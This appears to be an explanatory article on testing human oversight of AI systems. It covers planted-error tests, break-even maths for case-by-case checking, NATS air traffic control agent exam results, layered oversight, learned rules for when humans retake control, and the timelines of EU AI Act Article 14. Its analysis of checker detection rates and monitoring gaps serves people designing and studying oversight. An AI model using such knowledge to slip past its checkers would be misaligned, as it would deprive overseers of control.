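When a person checks a recommendation before anyone acts on it, the time available for the whole response runs from when the recommendation appears to the decision deadline. If an operator has ten minutes to choose a switching plan and takes twenty to find a mistake, the test should count the mistake as missed.

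The proposal compares planting flaws to a practice in medical laboratories. Laboratories must test samples whose results are known but withheld from them, alongside real patients' samples, or face sanctions. A grid company could do the same during live operation only if something reliably blocked a planted plan after an operator accepted it. A simulator avoids the danger of a flawed plan being carried out, though operators may be more careful when they know they are being tested.

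The company also needs to know how well the software and the person do separately. The simulator can carry out every recommendation unchecked, and other participants can handle similar scenarios without advice. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) call appropriate reliance on AI "synergy", which at its best lets people and AI together outperform either alone. If the pair does better than the person alone but worse than the software alone, the advice is helping the person, but the checker is making the software's results worse.

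AI systems with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of human checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%.

### When checking pays for itself

Suppose the test shows that a checker catches 60% of wrong recommendations and rejects 10% of good ones. If 5% of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, the checker's decisions will be as follows.

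| Recommendations | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 50 wrong | 20 | 30 |
| 950 good | 855 | 95 |

The checker makes 115 mistakes, while the software would have made only 50 by itself. Checking can still be worthwhile if wrong acceptances cost much more than wrong rejections. Before labour costs, it pays if

30 × cost of a wrong acceptance > 95 × cost of a wrong rejection

A wrong acceptance therefore has to cost more than about 3.2 times as much as a wrong rejection. For other error rates, the break-even ratio is

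(share of good recommendations × share of those rejected) ÷ (share of wrong recommendations × share of those caught)

| Recommendations that are wrong | Wrong ones caught | Good ones rejected | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 10% | 3.2 |
| 5% | 44%, as in *EduPanel* | 10% | 4.3 |
| 5% | 60% | 5% | 1.6 |
| 1% | 60% | 10% | 16.5 |

The last row shows that checking becomes harder to justify as the software improves, unless the checker improves too. A checker who rejects 10% of good advice does a lot of damage when almost all the advice is good.

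Telling people to be more suspicious may not help. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a signal detection task, in which people look for signs of a problem until they have enough evidence to act. In the standard mathematical model of such tasks, people who need less evidence catch more errors but also raise more false alarms. If the checker in the example became suspicious enough to reject 20% of good recommendations, they would catch about 76% of the wrong ones in this model. They would stop 8 more wrong recommendations and refuse 95 more good ones, which would be worthwhile only if a wrong acceptance did about 12 times as much harm as a wrong rejection. Better evidence, such as a list of recent delivery dates, could help the checker catch more errors without raising more false alarms.

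The cost of the checker's time can outweigh the savings from checking. If a wrong acceptance costs 500 and a wrong rejection costs 100, the checker saves 15,000 and loses 9,500, for a net saving of 5,500, or 5.50 per recommendation. A ten-minute check by someone who costs 40 an hour costs 6.67, so the company would lose money by checking everything.

The calculation also assumes that the errors people catch cost as much as the ones they miss. Suppose a quick error costs 200 and a slow one 800, so that the average is still 500. The checker who catches 22 quick errors and 8 slow ones then saves 10,800 instead of 15,000. Subtracting the cost of wrong rejections leaves only 1,300 to pay for 1,000 checks.

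A checker who catches 30 of 50 planted errors could have a true detection rate between about 46% and 73%, which puts the break-even ratio between roughly 2.6 and 4.1. The break-even calculation assumes that rejecting a bad recommendation prevents all the harm it would have caused, but the checker's own choice might be no better. The tester can check this by running that choice in the simulator.

### How instructors graded air traffic control software

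Air traffic control instructors judge trainees' decisions without waiting for an accident. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) had instructors do the same for two AI agents at NATS, the UK's main provider of air traffic services. One agent, Hawk, follows rules that its developers based on training materials and interviews with experts. The other, Falcon, uses an optimiser to search for safe and efficient routes.

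The agents took an adapted version of the simulator exam for new controllers. They could practise on about 30 exercises but could not access the exam exercises beforehand. In each round, an agent handled three half-hour exercises while an instructor watched and wrote a report. A separate assessor used the reports to decide whether the agent was satisfactory in each area. Both agents took the exam in January 2025, and Hawk took it again in August after its developers revised the agent.

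| Agent and exam | Satisfactory in | Unsatisfactory in |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January | None | All four areas |
| Hawk, August | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

An agent must be satisfactory in every area to pass, so neither agent passed. In an article published by CANSO, an association of air traffic service providers, project staff say that one agent's main problem was a lack of processing power rather than its logic. The written reports helped developers fix other weaknesses. For example, after an assessor noted that Hawk's plans seemed short-term, its developers had it identify conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance.

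Falcon failed on safety even though it never let two aircraft come closer than the minimum distance. NATS teaches controllers to give instructions that will keep aircraft apart without further instructions, even if the weather changes or a pilot responds slowly. Falcon's instructions didn't always do this. If the assessor had counted only losses of separation, Falcon would have had a perfect safety record.

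The same approach would help where outcomes are delayed. A tester could ask whether an order would still cover demand if the next delivery came a week late. The answer is available immediately and doesn't depend on whether the supplier happened to be on time.

Expert grades are only useful if experts broadly agree. In a separate test, at least seven instructors graded each of 19 recorded exercises, some performed by human trainees and some by AI. The instructors' agreement was 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they agreed about as closely on the AI's exercises as on the trainees'. That score is much better than chance, but one instructor's grade is an imprecise measure.

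The trials tested the agents, not the people who might one day check them. NATS's simulator could be used to test those people too. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes how controllers can inspect an agent's planned manoeuvres, replay a session and take over individual aircraft. A tester could plant unsafe instructions in the agent's plan and record how often the controllers step in before two aircraft get too close.

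### Deciding who checks what

A person who approves recommendations one at a time can't catch every kind of error. A planner, for example, may find each order reasonable without noticing that deliveries have gradually slowed. Gaube and colleagues propose at least three layers of oversight to cover such gaps. In the real-time layer, people correct individual outputs. In the systemic layer, they look for problems across many cases and recalibrate or redesign the system. In the compliance layer, they enforce legal and contractual duties.

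In the warehouse, the planner would check each order, an analyst would compare the stored delivery times with the actual ones every month, and a compliance officer would make sure both checks took place. The planner could also report a suspicious order to the analyst. Planting an error, such as an outdated delivery time, would show whether this works. The planner might miss the error, but the analyst might then find it at the end of the month.

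Gaube and colleagues also list what a person needs to step in. The relevant information must be available, and the person must notice it and interpret it correctly. They also need the authority and skill to act, and an intervention must still be possible. Delay can affect the first and last of these conditions, because the evidence may arrive late and the remedy may no longer work by then.

The researchers turned these ideas into a template for documenting oversight and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, the template revealed that two people shared responsibility in a way that could let each leave a problem to the other. The researchers did not measure whether organisations using the template catch more errors.

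### Alternatives to approving every case

If the calculation shows that case-by-case approval costs more than it saves, a company can limit the harm from bad recommendations in other ways.

One way is to make actions reversible. For the warehouse whose supplier may have slowed down, the right order is 10 units if deliveries still take three weeks and 15 if they now take four. Next week's delivery will show which is true, because 20 units should arrive in the first case and 10 in the second. If the supplier allows cancellations for a week, the planner can order 15 now and cancel 5 if 20 units arrive. This works only if the evidence arrives before the cancellation period ends. Order caps can limit the damage when cancellation isn't possible.

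A company can also introduce the software in stages. Suppose the company orders each of 100 products once a day, and deliveries take 42 days. If it used the software for every product immediately, it would place 4,200 orders before the first delivery arrived. Starting with five products would reduce that to 210. That is still more than the 69 outcomes needed in the earlier example to detect a doubling of bad results, and would be enough if the five products were typical and their outcomes independent.

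Before using the software, a company can run it alongside the people who do the work. Karp and Iannotta describe NATS's plans for such a trial in 2026. An AI agent would receive live flight data through a one-way feed and give instructions only to simulated aircraft, so it could not affect real flights. Researchers would compare its performance with that of the controllers on duty. The comparison would depend on the simulator, however, because the simulated aircraft would soon be in different places from the real ones.

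An AI tool called SMART began operating at several airports around Washington in September 2026. *Concerns fly as AI is integrated into air traffic control* (Klawans, 2026) reports that many experts are sceptical of it. The US transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, said that AI would enter the country's airspace gradually and remain under human oversight (Ryan, 2026, *Duffy*). Controllers keep the final decision, according to *New AI system launched to assist air traffic controllers with flight routes* (WFTV, 2026). They can therefore reject bad advice, but only a test can show how often they would recognise it.

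### When to take back control

Software that acts without approval needs a rule for when a person should take over. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, developed one for cases in which errors come in clusters. An AI agent that misreads a file, for example, may base its next steps on the mistake. In their model, each incident temporarily raises the risk of another:

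incident rate = baseline rate + what remains of the effect of each past incident

In records of AI agents' work, models that used past incidents predicted later ones better than models that didn't. The researchers then trained a supervisor program on simulated projects. It chose when to switch between human and AI control and how much checking to do, weighing work quality and risk against the human labour and handovers required.

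The learned rule did better than leaving either the AI or the human in control throughout. Its choices depended strongly on the size of the clusters. In projects that began under AI control, people were in charge 0.9% of the time when each incident had half its normal effect on later risk, 46.4% at the normal level and 73.6% at one and a half times that level. Higher handover costs made the rule more likely to leave control with whoever had started.

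The model assumes that the supervisor learns of each incident promptly, and Yan and colleagues leave detection delays to future work. If the extra risk after an incident halves every two weeks, but the company takes six weeks to discover the incident, the planner would take over when only an eighth of the extra risk remained. By then, further bad orders might already be on their way.

In a slow system, a company should therefore base the rule on early evidence. A planner might take over after two late deliveries in a row and return control after someone has corrected the delivery time and four deliveries have arrived when expected. Requiring more evidence to return control than to take it would prevent constant switching. Nobody has tested these numbers, but a company could try them in its simulator.

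A person who takes over from the software also inherits its open orders, and a planner without a list of them may order the same goods again. Gaube and colleagues stress that people need to understand the current situation before they can take control safely, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that long use of AI can weaken the skills this requires. A test should therefore include some handovers and score what the person does in the following weeks.

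### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with oversight measures that match each system's risks, autonomy and context. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text. The table lists what the people overseeing a system must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, and how delay can make this harder.

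| What people must be able to do | Difficulty in a slow system |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect anomalies | Some anomalies appear only in later outcomes |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Late outcomes give people few reminders |
| Interpret its output correctly | The right action may depend on goods already on order |
| Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The company may be unable to cancel the action |
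| Intervene, or stop it in a safe state | Earlier orders keep arriving, and stock runs out if nobody places new ones |

Article 14 also requires two qualified people to confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for areas such as policing and border control.

Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement, because the students in the life-support experiments had all heard that the aid could be wrong, and some still followed its wrong diagnosis. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum detection rate or require tests with planted errors, although passing such a test would be good evidence that people can oversee a system effectively.

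These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, applies them from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems in use before those dates generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

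Annex III includes AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water. The amendment narrows "safety component" to systems intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. It excludes systems intended only to improve performance or efficiency. A tool that prevents dangerous overloads could therefore be high-risk, while one that only makes grid operation cheaper might not be. Ordinary software for ordering stock would usually fall outside the category.

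When the Commission writes detailed aviation safety rules for AI safety components, it must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account, including Article 14. For machinery, most of the Act's high-risk rules no longer apply directly. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.
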